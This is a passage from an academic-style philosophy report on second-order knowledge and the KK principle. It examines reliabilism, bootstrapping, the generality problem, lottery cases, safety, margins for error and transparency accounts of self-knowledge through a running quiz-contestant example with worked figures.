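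A single standard of normality makes knowledge too easy to get. Suppose someone looks out of the window and knows that it is raining. Conditions must then be normal. She now glances at the kitchen clock, which stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Clocks normally show the right time, so the theory implies that she knows what time it is, and surely she doesn't. The obvious repair is to say that conditions are normal for looking at the weather but abnormal for reading that clock. But then conditions may also be normal for knowing that p and abnormal for knowing that one knows it, so the proof of KK needs a further argument that this can't happen.

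The use of cues suggests that someone can know something and be right only by luck that she knows it. She may remember perfectly well who wrote a novel, but her only reason for thinking that she knows may be that the title looks familiar from that morning's newspaper. Her memory is working normally, but her way of judging what she remembers isn't.

The four-step argument's conclusion is only that cues can produce second-order knowledge, which can be true even if KK is false. KK is a claim about every case of knowledge, so one knower who can't tell that she knows would refute it. The contestant passed over eight answers that she knew, and if cues were her only way of telling, she may not have been in a position to know that she knew them. That would refute KK without casting doubt on the 72 verdicts she got right.

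A more recent argument against KK doesn't undermine those verdicts either. In *KK is Wrong Because We Say So*, Hawthorne and Goldstein (2024) imagine that Dudley says that he knows that p but that he doesn't have a hundred levels of knowledge about it, where the second level is knowing that he knows, and so on. If KK were true, he would know that he had all hundred, so he wouldn't deny it. Yet people like Dudley do deny such things. Even if this shows that Dudley lacks one of the hundred levels, it doesn't show that he lacks the second.

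### Reliable beliefs out of nowhere

The best-known objections to premise 1 describe people who are reliable but have no idea why. In 1980, Laurence BonJour gave the example of a clairvoyant called Norman. In Beddor's retelling, Norman's hunches about distant events are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against having such a power. One day he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it.

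BonJour thinks Norman is irrational, whatever he believes about his powers. If he believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to believe it. If he doesn't, then as far as he can tell he could not have found out where the president is, and he ought to dismiss the idea as an unfounded hunch.

Keith Lehrer's example is Truetemp, who has brain surgery and doesn't know that it left a device in his head. The device measures the temperature very accurately and gives him the corresponding thought. When he finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, he believes it without checking. He doesn't seem to know the temperature, even though his beliefs about it are reliable.

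Someone who judges by the feeling of knowing can seem like Truetemp, because she doesn't know what produces the feeling. Koriat had to run experiments to find out. But she has had the feeling thousands of times, and she has often learned from teachers, friends and reference books whether she was right. Norman has no such history. So one can agree with BonJour about Norman and still accept many everyday judgements based on cues, though perhaps not a person's first one.

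Reliabilists have several replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes one that Goldman developed later. In this reply, people keep something like mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance is probably on neither list, but it closely resembles suspect powers such as extra-sensory perception, which may well be on the bad list. So people call Norman's belief unjustified even when they hear that his hunches are reliable. This reply explains their reaction but doesn't show that it is correct.

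A related reply judges Norman's process by how well it works in our world, where hunches about faraway presidents are usually wrong. Beddor points out that this reply helps less with Truetemp, because nobody in our world has his device. The device works very well in the most similar worlds where people do have it.

Jack Lyons holds that a belief that doesn't rest on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as vision does. A surgeon's implant fails this test, and Norman's power sounds like a recent accident. Lyons contrasts Norman with an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance and uses it as we use our eyes. The alien's belief does seem justified. The feeling of knowing would probably pass the test too, if it counts as non-inferential in Lyons's sense. Beddor doubts that origins matter so much. He imagines a cousin of the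 alien who is born without the power but gets an even more reliable one from radioactive waste an hour after birth.

### No reason for doubt

The most useful reply here is a case in Goldman's original paper, in which Jones has genuine memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones still believes what he remembers. His memory is reliable, but his beliefs no longer seem justified, because he is ignoring strong evidence against them.

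Goldman considered requiring that a subject also believe, by a reliable process, that her belief is reliable. He rejected this because young children and animals have justified beliefs without thinking about where their beliefs come from. Instead, he proposed that a reliable belief is justified as long as the subject had no other reliable process available that would have made her give it up. Jones had such a process, since he could have taken proper account of what his parents said.

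The same condition may also explain the case of Norman, the clairvoyant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman suggested in 1986 that Norman has some justification at first but then loses it. Norman presumably knows that people can't usually locate presidents by hunch, and Truetemp presumably knows that people can't usually feel half a degree, so each has reason to doubt himself. BonJour could reply that Norman, by stipulation, has no evidence either way. But it is hard to imagine a normal adult who knows nothing about how people find out where others are, and it is much less clear that such a person would be irrational.

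Premise 1 should therefore say that a true belief is knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it and the subject has no reason for doubt, usually with a further condition, such as safety, to exclude luck. If the host warns the contestant that half the questions in the next round are traps, she can no longer trust a feeling of familiarity as she did before. Even if the next question is straightforward and she knows the answer, she may not know that she knows it.

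Philosophers still dispute exactly when a reason for doubt removes justification. Goldman's version has trouble when one reason for doubt is itself open to doubt, as when Jones learns that his parents are practical jokers. Goldman also admitted that his notion of an available process was vague. He wanted to include recalling old evidence and considering what it implies, but not gathering new evidence. The contestant can therefore trust her cues without looking everything up first.

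### Animal and reflective knowledge

Ernest Sosa takes a middle position by distinguishing animal knowledge from reflective knowledge. Animal knowledge is belief that is true because of the subject's competence, whether or not she has thought about that competence. Reflective knowledge also requires some grasp of the belief's source and of why that source can be trusted. If clairvoyance counts as a competence, Norman could have animal knowledge of where the president is, but he has no reflective knowledge of it.

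Judgements about one's own knowledge can be animal or reflective knowledge. The student who feels that she knows the string may have animal knowledge that she knows it. The reader of the Eisenhower biography is closer to reflective knowledge, because she can say why having read the book makes it likely that she knows his age. The student could also get closer to reflective knowledge by learning that she can usually recognise strings she half remembers.

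Reflective knowledge is different from second-order knowledge, though both involve thinking about one's own beliefs. Second-order knowledge is knowledge that one knows something, and it may itself be merely animal. The two are closely related in Sosa's later work, where reflective knowledge that p requires a competent belief that one's belief that p is competent. A good judgement from cues might then help make the contestant's knowledge of an answer reflective.

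Sosa's distinction explains why people disagree about whether Norman knows, since some may mean something more demanding by "knows" than others do. It also lets an opponent of reliabilism grant that cues yield second-order knowledge of the animal kind while insisting that the reflective kind is what matters. Reflective knowledge requires a person to have some reason to trust her cues.

### Checking a gauge against itself

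Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how she might get it too easily. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge, which is reliable, though she has no prior reason to think it works. When it reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She infers that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is generally reliable.

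It seems that a reliabilist should approve of each step. Looking at the gauge is a reliable way to learn its reading, trusting it is a reliable way to learn how much fuel there is, and the rest is ordinary reasoning. Yet Roxanne has never checked the gauge against anything but its own readings. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Vogel takes it to show that reliabilism makes justification too easy to get.

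Stewart Cohen replied in 2002 that the problem arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory that lets people gain justified beliefs from a source before they have justification for thinking the source reliable. Rejecting all such theories would create another problem. If people had to check a source before trusting it, they would need a second source for the check and a third to check the second, and it is hard to see how anyone could begin.

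The contestant would be bootstrapping if she used her feelings of knowing to assess those same feelings. She felt that she knew 76 answers. Suppose she assumes that each feeling was correct and gives herself a score of 76 out of 76. In fact she was wrong four times, and she would have given herself the same score if she had been wrong fifty times. On one proposed diagnosis, she is running a "no-lose investigation", which could never have counted against the claim it was meant to test.

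Jonathan Weisberg's diagnosis is that the intermediate conclusions make the final conclusion more probable than the original evidence did. A small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose the contestant thinks it equally likely that her feelings of knowing are good, with 95% of the answers they endorse being correct, or poor, with only 50% correct. Suppose too that she would have the feeling equally often in either case. After ten such feelings, with no answers checked, the probability that they are good is still 50%. If she learned that all ten answers were correct, it would be:

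0.95¹⁰ ÷ (0.95¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.599 ÷ 0.600 ≈ 99.8%

Bootstrapping takes the contestant from 50% to 99.8% by treating ten unchecked feelings as ten correct answers. A rule against this kind of feedback, or against no-lose investigations, would stop Roxanne from certifying her gauge but still let her use it. It would also allow the contestant's individual verdicts, because when she judges from familiarity that she knows an answer, she draws no conclusion about how reliable familiarity is. The four-step argument needs only those verdicts.

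The epistemologist who knows that reliabilism is true is in a more awkward position. If she infers from "I know the capital" that her memory was reliable, and repeats this for many other capitals, she is reasoning about her memory as Roxanne reasoned about the gauge. She should not count these inferences as a test of her memory, even if she was right every time she judged that she knew.

The contestant can test her feeling of knowing by writing down which answers she feels she knows and having someone mark them from an atlas. The results could show that the feeling is unreliable. Answering the same questions again next week isn't enough, because the answer key has to be independent of whatever she is testing. Someone who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably still think so, and feel just as sure. Asking Koriat's students the deceptive questions again might only have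 made them more confident in their mistakes.

Using an atlas means trusting her eyes and the people who made it, so she hasn't fully escaped Cohen's problem. But she is no longer relying on the feeling she wants to check. What she learns from the atlas also lets her give a reason, independent of her cues, for trusting them on later questions when she has no atlas.

But the atlas shows only which answers were correct, not which of them she knew. To identify the ones that were correct by luck, she would have to ask how she reached each answer, perhaps by checking her old school notes or trying to recite the rhyme she used for the rivers. The atlas will still give her a good estimate if lucky answers are rare, but not if she often reaches right answers from garbled rhymes.

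## How reliable the inference must be, and over which cases

Reliabilists require a "sufficiently reliable" process, and this report has so far treated the contestant's 95% success rate as sufficient. Goldman left the required rate open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds only that, for justification, it should be well above 50%. A deeper difficulty is that her way of judging has several success rates, of which 95% is only one.

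Suppose that ten of the hundred questions were deceptive, like the ones on which Koriat's students felt sure and did badly. She knows the answers to two of those ten but says "I know" for six, including those two. On the other ninety questions, she says "I know" 70 times and is always right. She says "I don't know" for the remaining 24 questions and is right about 16 of them. The last row of the table shows a different method, in which she ignores her cues and says "I know" every time.

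| Verdicts counted | Number | True | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know", all questions | 76 | 72 | 95% |
| "I know", ordinary questions | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| "I know", deceptive questions | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| "I know" and "I don't know", all questions | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| "I know" of every answer, ignoring cues | 100 | 80 | 80% |

One of the deceptive questions asks for the capital of Australia. She answers "Canberra" and correctly says that she knows it. Did her judgment that she knows it come from a process that is right 95% of the time, or 33%?

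### Which process?

A particular act of forming a belief happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only types of process have success rates, and every act belongs to countless types. A woman who looks out of her window and recognises a maple is using her eyes, and she is also identifying a tree by its leaves. She is also identifying a tree through a solid object, which is usually a poor method but works here because the object is a pane of glass. Reliabilists therefore have to say which type's success rate matters. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, think it is fatal to reliabilism.

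Broad process types lump good beliefs together with bad ones. A quick glance can justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not believing, from the same glance, that it has 4,000 leaves. Very narrow types can count bad reasoning as reliable. Conee and Feldman imagine a man who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he believes is the magic number for elms. If only elm leaves look exactly like that, the narrow process of believing "this is an elm" in response to that look never fails, although his reasoning is nonsense. If reliabilists chose whichever type gives the sensible answer in each case, their theory would not explain that answer.

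On several replies, the Canberra verdict belongs with the contestant's easy ones. Jack Lyons looks to psychology for the procedure the mind carries out and the conditions that affect it, such as lighting for vision. If a deceptive question produces the same speed and familiarity as an ordinary one, the procedure is probably the same. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) proposes that the relevant type depends on how a person forms her degree of confidence, which also seems to be the same for both. Erik Olsson relies on how ordinary people describe belief formation. In a study by Martin Jönsson, people who watched clips of characters reaching conclusions largely agreed on which verbs to use. An onlooker would probably say that the contestant went by how the answer felt on either question.

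These replies favour 95%, but they don't settle which questions to count. Conee and Feldman adopt William Alston's suggestion that a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths across a wide range of the situations people typically meet. The contestant's rate then depends on how common deceptive questions are. With 900 ordinary questions and 10 deceptive ones, she would be right in 702 of 706 "I know" verdicts, or 99%. With 90 of each, she would be right in 88 of 124, or 71%. It would be odd if she stopped knowing that she knows the capital of France just because the quiz setter had included more deceptive questions later in the quiz, when nothing in her head had changed.

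### Base rates and lotteries

The contestant could also reason from her record: "I know 80 of my 100 answers, so I know this one." A success rate of 80% may be too low for knowledge. But a better-read contestant who knows 999 of every 1,000 answers could reason the same way and be right 99.9% of the time. She would be right more often than the first contestant, at 95%, without considering any particular answer, and it still seems wrong to say that she knows, of each answer, that she knows it.

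Lotteries raise the same problem. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million has excellent reason to believe that it will lose. Most philosophers nevertheless deny that she knows this before the draw, however many tickets there are. If they are right, high probability is not enough for knowledge. But Stewart Cohen thinks that people can know such things by everyday standards, and that mentioning the chance of error raises the standards.

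*Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler 2005) turns the problem into an argument against reliabilism. Exactly one in every thousand widgets from a factory is defective. Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK". Jones carefully tests each one with a detector, but small slips give her an error rate of 0.3%. Smith is right 99.9% of the time and Jones apparently only 99.7%, yet Jones can know that a widget is sound and Smith can't. If Smith said flatly that a widget was sound, his manager would correct him by saying that he was only almost sure. Adler points out that Smith's method guarantees a mistake in every thousand, whereas Jones could get them all right.

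In *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, Comesaña replies that Jones is more reliable than Smith. Out of a million widgets, 999,000 are sound and 1,000 are defective. If the detector errs on 0.3% of each kind, it passes 996,003 sound widgets and 3 defective ones, so Jones's "OK" verdicts are right about 99.9997% of the time. It also rejects 2,997 sound widgets and 997 defective ones, so only a quarter of her "defective" verdicts are right. The 99.7% is an average over both kinds of verdict, as is the contestant's 88%. If the 0.3% instead means that 99.7% of "OK" readings are right, an "OK" reading should slightly lower Jones's confidence, because 99.9% of widgets are sound to begin with, and she would no longer seem better placed than Smith.

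This defends reliabilism on the comparison between Smith and Jones, but Smith still has a success rate of 99.9%. For those who think he isn't even justified, Comesaña offers another measure of reliability, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the belief is false

Smith's evidence is that the widget came from a batch with one defect in a thousand. He would have this evidence whether or not the widget was sound, so its likelihood ratio is 1. For an "OK" reading on Jones's detector, the ratio is 0.997 ÷ 0.003, or about 332.

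The contestant's cues lead her to say "I know" of 72 of the 80 answers she knows and 4 of the 20 she doesn't. Her ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, compared with 1 for the inference from her record. On the deceptive questions alone, she says "I know" of both answers she knows and 4 of the 8 she doesn't, for a ratio of 2. Her cues carry some information even there, but two-thirds of her "I know" verdicts are false. So a ratio above 1 can't be enough for knowledge either, and Comesaña leaves open how high it must be.

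### Cues that come from memory

The most promising way to avoid the lottery problem is to use a cue that her memory of the answer itself produces. Her overall record is the same for every question, but if "Paris" comes to mind at once, that is because she learned it, which is also why she knows it. Adler thinks reliabilists lost something when they moved away from causal theories of knowledge, which required an appropriate connection between what causes a belief and what makes it true. A cue like "Paris" coming to mind at once seems to provide that connection.

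A sceptic can reply that the cue only improves the contestant's odds, as a better lottery ticket would. She could reason, "I know 95% of the answers that come to me like this, so I know this one," which has the same form as Smith's reasoning about widgets. John Hawthorne, whom Adler discusses, treats many ordinary predictions the same way. People hesitate to say flatly that a healthy young man won't have a heart attack next week, much as they hesitate to say that a ticket will lose. Adler answers that people hesitate because their attention has been drawn to a possibility that their background knowledge had already ruled out. That answer may help the contestant in everyday life, but if a quiz contains traps, her background knowledge may not rule them out.

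The sceptic is right that a causal link to memory isn't enough, since memory also produces "Sydney". But he goes too far if he treats all cues alike, because whether a cue helps depends on what would have happened if the person had not known the answer. Judging by the topic of a question is the most like judging a lottery ticket by its odds. Someone who knows 95% of geography answers, and judges by topic alone, will also say "I know" about the other 5%. The familiarity of the question comes from memory, but it may only reflect her having seen its words that morning. Speed of recall comes from the search for this particular answer, so it is more likely to be different when she doesn't know it.

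### Safety and sensitivity

Philosophers have two standard ways of making this precise. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. It is safe if a belief formed in the same way could not easily have been false. Smith's beliefs about sound widgets are not sensitive, because he would have stamped the widgets "OK" even if they had been defective.

The contestant's belief that she knows the capital of France passes both tests. If she had never learned it, no name would have come to mind so readily, and she would not have said "I know". Judging this way would also not have misled her about whether she knew it in any similar situation.

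Her belief that she knows the capital of Australia is more doubtful. Suppose she learned it in a single geography lesson. Without that lesson, "Sydney" would have come to mind just as quickly and she would still have said "I know", so her belief is not sensitive. Whether it is safe depends on how easily she could have missed the lesson. If she nearly stayed at home that day, it isn't safe. If she had lived in Canberra for a year, her belief could be safe without being sensitive, because she could not easily have failed to know the answer.

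Even that is too generous if the similar situations include other questions she might have been asked. The quiz setter could easily have chosen another deceptive question, and her cues mislead her on four of the ten. So safety doesn't avoid the generality problem, because it still depends on what counts as judging in the same way.

Knowledge may not require safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Neta and Rohrbaugh. A man pours himself a glass of pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. She very nearly lost, and if she had, she would have slipped a tasteless poison into his glass. He seems to know that the water is pure, although he could easily have been wrong. Perhaps the contestant who nearly missed her lesson also knows that she knows. But her position is worse than his, because the same cues did mislead her on four other questions.

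### Margins for error

Safety also causes problems on ordinary questions. Williamson's argument about the woman who slowly warms up relied on it, and he has a related argument about estimates. In it, someone looks at a distant tree that is 600 inches tall. She can't judge its height to the inch, so if she knows that it isn't *n* inches tall, it isn't *n* + 1 inches tall either. This is a margin-for-error principle. She knows that the tree isn't one inch tall. If KK were true, she would know that she knows this. If she also knew the principle and drew every consequence, she would know that the tree isn't two inches tall, then that it isn't three, and eventually that it isn't 600. But it is 600 inches tall, so Williamson concludes that KK is false.

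An example from Williamson, in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, helps show how someone can know something without knowing that she knows it. Someone looks across a room at a clock with one hand and no markings. She can judge the hand's position to within two minutes either way, and it is pointing at 12 minutes past. She knows that it is somewhere from 10 to 14. But for all she knows, it is at 14, and if it were, she could not have excluded 16. So for all she knows, she doesn't know that it is somewhere from 10 to 14.

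She does have second-order knowledge of a less precise claim, that the hand is between 8 and 16, because she would know this wherever the hand was between 10 and 14. For third-order knowledge, she has to widen the range again, to between 6 and 18.

Williamson admits that the simple model is idealised, because it assumes that the observer draws every consequence of what she knows and in effect knows exactly how good her eyesight is. But he argues that KK still fails in more realistic models that treat every position on the clock alike. Others disagree. Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré, for instance, have argued that margins for error are compatible with KK.

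The same reasoning applies to memory if knowing an answer comes in degrees. Suppose memories have strengths from 0 to 100, a strength of 60 is enough for knowledge, and the contestant can feel the strength of a memory only to within 5. She knows an answer with a strength of 62. But an answer with a strength of 58 could have felt the same, and she would have been wrong to say that she knew it, so her verdict is true but not safe. With a strength of 80, her verdict would be safe, because any answer that felt the same would also be strong enough for knowledge. Some of her 70 true verdicts on ordinary questions may therefore fall short of second-order knowledge, even though she made no mistakes. The eight known answers she passed over may also lie close to the boundary, in which case her caution was reasonable.

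### Feeling certain

Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, suggests that people can feel how much room for error they have, at least when judging what they see. If so, cues could do more than sort answers into good and bad groups. He starts from experiments in which people and monkeys had to classify a pattern as dense or sparse. When the experimenters added a key for skipping a trial, both made fewer mistakes. People said they pressed the key when they felt unsure.

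Dokic proposes that one mechanism classifies the pattern and another monitors how well the classification is going, perhaps by registering how stable the visual system's response is. Two patterns may both look dense, but only the one that is clearly dense makes the observer feel certain. He suggests that in normal conditions she feels certain only when her belief is safe, though she may also have safe beliefs without feeling certain of them. The further the pattern is from the boundary, the more certain she should feel and the more levels of knowledge she should have, though she couldn't tell from the feeling how many.

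The proposal is speculative, and Dokic says it is still an open question how the monitoring works. He also sets aside illusory feelings, which psychologists can easily produce. He thinks it plausible that feelings of certainty about non-perceptual beliefs track safety too, by responding to how easily the thinking goes, but he doesn't work out what the margin for error would be. The deceptive questions are a problem for this extension because wrong answers to them can come easily. If they count as abnormal conditions, the contestant may be unable to tell when conditions are normal.

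Feeling certain isn't enough for second-order knowledge. A monkey that skips difficult patterns can tell when it knows, but it may have no concept of knowledge and so no belief that it knows. People have the concept, but Dokic points out that they can be unsure whether what they feel is certainty.

### If calibration is all she has

The well-read contestant can be perfectly calibrated by being 99.9% confident every time that she knows the answer, just as the first contestant could by being 85% confident that each answer was correct. But she would have been just as confident that she knew an answer when she didn't. If the usual view of lotteries is right, she doesn't know, for any answer, that she knows it.

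Using cues doesn't fully remove the problem. The first contestant could put 95% on each of the 76 answers she says she knows and be calibrated over the whole quiz. But she knows all 70 of those answers that are to ordinary questions, and only two of the six that are to deceptive ones. The 95% is right only for that mixture of questions, and she gives the same figure for "Canberra" as for "Paris". To know that she knows the capital of Australia, she needs a cue that would have been missing if she hadn't known it, or at least one that couldn't easily have misled her.

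## Views that require a first-person method

Many philosophers think the contestant shouldn't need a better cue, because she has a way of knowing her own mind that nobody else can use to know it. If she relies on cues, they would say, she is treating herself as she might treat another contestant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists two features that are supposed to distinguish self-knowledge from other knowledge: it is especially secure, and people sometimes get it by an exclusively first-personal method. Writers often call both "privileged access" without distinguishing them, a phrase Gilbert Ryle used in 1949 for a view he was attacking.

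### Peculiar and privileged access

In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne distinguishes peculiar access from privileged access. People have peculiar access to their own minds if they can learn about them by a method that they can't use on anyone else's. They have privileged access if their beliefs about their own minds are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's minds. Jim, sitting quietly in his office, has peculiar access to his desire for a cup of tea because he can tell that he wants one without watching what he does. To find out whether his colleague Pam wants coffee, he has to ask her or notice that she is heading for the kitchen. His access is also privileged because he is less likely to be wrong about his tea than about her coffee. Pam may have had her coffee already and be looking for a biscuit.

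Moods are a case of peculiar access without privileged access. Someone may be able to detect her own anxiety in a way her friends can't, and still be a worse judge of it than they are. Byrne thinks the old joke in which one behaviourist greets another with "You're fine! How am I?" is close to ordinary wisdom about moods.

Privileged access without peculiar access is also possible. Ryle wrote that John Doe finds out about himself in the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. Even if that were literally true, Doe might know himself best because he is always in his own company. A contestant who judged herself only from recordings of her old quizzes could be more accurate than a friend who had seen fewer of them, because she would have more evidence, though no special method.

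A method that doesn't depend on evidence can still be unreliable. In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne illustrates this with a clairvoyant to whom the winners of horse races simply occur. The clairvoyant uses no evidence, and he may be wrong most of the time. Byrne is rejecting a view he finds in Donald Davidson, that such a method must be reliable because there is no evidence to misread.

Byrne counts knowing that one knows as another case of peculiar access without privileged access. Jim's evidence that Pam knows who directed *The Searchers* is that she is a film buff, but he needs no such evidence to tell that he knows it himself. But it is harder for Jim to know that he knows that John Ford directed the film than to know that Ford directed it, assuming, as Byrne does, that the KK principle is false.

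Whether this really shows a lack of privileged access depends on the comparison. In that paper, Byrne compares beliefs about one's own mind both with beliefs about other minds and with beliefs about the world. In *Introspection and Evidence*, he compares them only with beliefs about other minds. A novice astronomer who mistakes the pole star for Venus is a poor judge of whether he is seeing a planet. But he is probably a worse judge of whether his colleague is seeing one, because her telescope may not be pointing where he thinks. By this second standard, Jim could have privileged access to what he knows and still often be wrong about it. (Machine-learning papers often use the term in yet another sense, for information that an observer lacks.)

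### Looking outward

One candidate for the first-person method is an inner sense, an idea that goes back at least to John Locke. On this view, people detect their own mental states with something like an internal scanner. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, describes a modern version by Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who picture a person's beliefs as sentences in a box. When she is asked whether she believes that p, a mechanism looks for "p" in the box and, if it is there, writes "I believe that p". Like Hart's monitor for memory, this mechanism would respond to stored mistakes as well as stored facts, so finding "p" doesn't settle whether she knows that p.

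Other philosophers think that simply being in pain puts a person in a position to know that she is in pain, without her having to detect it. Applied to knowledge, this would mean that knowing p puts her in a position to know that she knows p. But that is the KK principle, so it can't be used to argue for the principle.

The most important candidate for a first-person method here comes from Gareth Evans, who pointed out in 1982 that people often answer questions about their beliefs without thinking about themselves. If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about armies and alliances, just as you would if she had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

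Byrne turns Evans's remark into a rule. He begins with rules for forming ordinary beliefs, such as "If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon." Someone follows this rule if she believes that it will rain because she recognises, and so knows, that the clouds are dark grey. She merely tries to follow it if she only believes that they are, perhaps because she is wearing sunglasses. His rule for self-knowledge is:

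BEL: If p, believe that you believe that p.

BEL seems unable to fail when a person applies it to herself. To use it, she must take p as her premise, which requires believing p, so her conclusion that she believes p is true even if p is false. The same rule would be hopeless for other people's beliefs. There may be a coin in my pocket, but it doesn't follow that Pam believes there is. On Byrne's account, this difference explains why people are better judges of their own beliefs than of other people's, and why nobody can use the method to learn what someone else believes.

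BEL is both a first-person method and a form of inference. Defenders of cues and defenders of BEL can therefore agree that people infer what they believe. They disagree about whether the inference must be one that only the person herself can make. Byrne holds that the inference needn't start from evidence, because he accepts Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. If she falsely believes that it is raining, she doesn't know that it is, so her inference that she believes it starts from no evidence.

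### Doubts about the rule for belief

BEL may sometimes give false results if judging that something is true differs from believing it. Roche, in *Knowing What One Believes*, discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of an administrator who judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country. Her hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it, but if she used BEL, she would conclude that she does. Roche therefore claims only that people's judgements tend to match what they already believed, provided that they don't learn anything new or see a new implication of what they knew before. Silins, in *Introspection and Inference*, likewise treats judging that p as a fallible guide to believing that p.

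Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raises a different worry, that someone who considers whether there will be a third world war may form an opinion on the spot and so learn what she believes now rather than what she believed when she was asked. This matters less for the contestant, who has just given her answer and wants to know her current attitude to it.

Another difficulty is that BEL applies only when people have an opinion, but they can also tell when they have none. According to *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a critical review of Byrne's book, Byrne adds one rule for concluding that one has no view and another for judging how confident one is. Both start from how well placed the person is to know. For example, I can tell that I have no view about whether it is raining in New Delhi because I am nowhere near the city and haven't read its newspapers today.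 Byrne expects people to use a mixture of cues for this, and the cues can mislead. So even the best-known transparency theory relies on cues for some self-knowledge.

### From belief to knowledge

Byrne has also proposed a rule for second-order knowledge, and Das and Salow build their defence of the KK principle on it:

KNOW: If p, believe that you know that p.

In their everyday example, a man packing for a holiday wonders whether to take his address book so that he can send postcards. He goes through his friends one by one, recalling where each lives, and concludes that he knows all the addresses. He has been thinking about streets and towns, and hasn't asked how good his memory is.

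Someone who follows KNOW starts from a premise she knows and concludes that she knows it, so her conclusion must be true. Das and Salow compare this with two other inferences. A person who hears the doorbell and infers that someone is at the door can be wrong even though she knows that the bell rang, because the wiring may be faulty. But if she knows that there is a sheep in the field and deduces that there is a sheep or a cow, she can't be wrong. KNOW is like this deduction in that neither can lead from knowledge to a false belief.

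Most philosophers accept that, with some exceptions, people are in a position to know the obvious consequences of what they know. If KNOW works like deduction, KK should hold with the same exceptions. A man who can dial a friend's number only by muscle memory can't work out how many sixes it contains, and he can't use the number as a premise to conclude that he knows it. Reflection can also prevent an inference. Someone who knows that she will teach logic next year may be unable to infer that she won't die in an accident first, because thinking about accidents makes her less sure that she will teach. Similarly, someone who remembers that Germany won the 2014 World Cup may start to doubt her memory when she asks herself whether she knows it. Das and Salow defend a version of KK that allows for such cases.

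### Following and trying to follow

Das and Salow acknowledge that KNOW, unlike deduction, can lead from a true belief to a false one, since some true beliefs aren't knowledge. This makes KNOW vulnerable to Williamson's argument from margins for error. Das and Salow imagine Mr Magoo, who can judge the heights of trees only to within five inches. Looking at a 100-inch tree, he knows that it is at least 95 inches tall, and he uses KNOW to conclude that he knows this.

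But he could easily have made the same judgement about a 98-inch tree. He would then have been right about the tree, but by too small a margin to know it, and KNOW would have led him to believe falsely that he knew. So his actual belief that he knows seems unsafe.

Whether a belief is safe depends on other beliefs formed by the same method, so the objection depends on what counts as the same method. If Mr Magoo's method is following KNOW, it includes only inferences from things he knows. The inference he might have made about the 98-inch tree doesn't count, because he would only have been trying to follow the rule. His belief is then safe, and so is every other belief that anyone reaches by following KNOW. If his method is merely trying to follow KNOW, the inference about the 98-inch tree counts and his belief is unsafe.

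To support the first option, Das and Salow return to the example of the field. A woman sees a sheep in it and infers that there is a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped. If it had, someone would have stopped her from looking and falsely told her that there was a sheep there, and she would have drawn the same inference. She surely knows that there is a sheep or a cow. But if her way of reaching that conclusion was merely to try to make a valid deduction, the conclusion is unsafe, because she could easily have reached a false conclusion in the same way. Das and Salow conclude that only inferences from known premises should count as the same way, and they apply this standard to KNOW.

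A critic could say instead that the woman's method was deduction from what she saw. Her conclusion would then be safe, because the false premise would have come from hearsay rather than sight. Mr Magoo's belief would still be unsafe, because he sees the tree in either case. Das and Salow reply that a description of how someone formed a belief should help to explain why it is true, without irrelevant detail. If a ball released at the rim of a basin ends up at the bottom, its exact starting point doesn't help to explain why, since it would have ended up there anyway. Similarly, the woman is right because she started from something she knew, and it doesn't matter whether she knew it by sight.

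This explains well why deductions from knowledge come out true, but it is less clear that KNOW deserves the same treatment. Nobody expects a person making a deduction to check its premise, whereas a judgement that one knows is about the premise. Das and Salow allow that opponents may refuse to treat the two inferences alike. They argue that even then, safety gives no decisive argument against KK, because nothing else settles what counts as the same way of forming a belief.

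If Das and Salow are right, externalists have another way to keep KK besides Greco's. Unlike Greco, they don't need reliability to recur at each level. A person can base her belief that she knows directly on her knowledge, and a belief based this way can't be false, so it is reliable whatever else is true of her. They think this removes the main reason for denying that the belief is knowledge, though they don't claim that every reliable belief is knowledge.

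### A rule that always answers yes

In the quiz, KNOW doesn't help the contestant distinguish the answers she knows from those she doesn't. She believes all 100 of her answers, so she can try to apply the rule to every one. If she does, she says "I know" 100 times and is right 80 times.

| Method | Verdicts | True | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe this", trying to follow BEL | 100 | 100 | 100% |
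| "I know this", trying to follow KNOW | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| "I know this", following KNOW | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| "I know this", judging by cues | 76 | 72 | 95% |

BEL gets every case right because it is meant to detect whether she has the premise. Having the premise is only part of what makes KNOW's conclusion true. She can use her 15 wrong answers and 5 lucky ones as premises just as she can use the 80 she knows, so her attempts to follow KNOW have a likelihood ratio of 1, compared with 4.5 for her cues.

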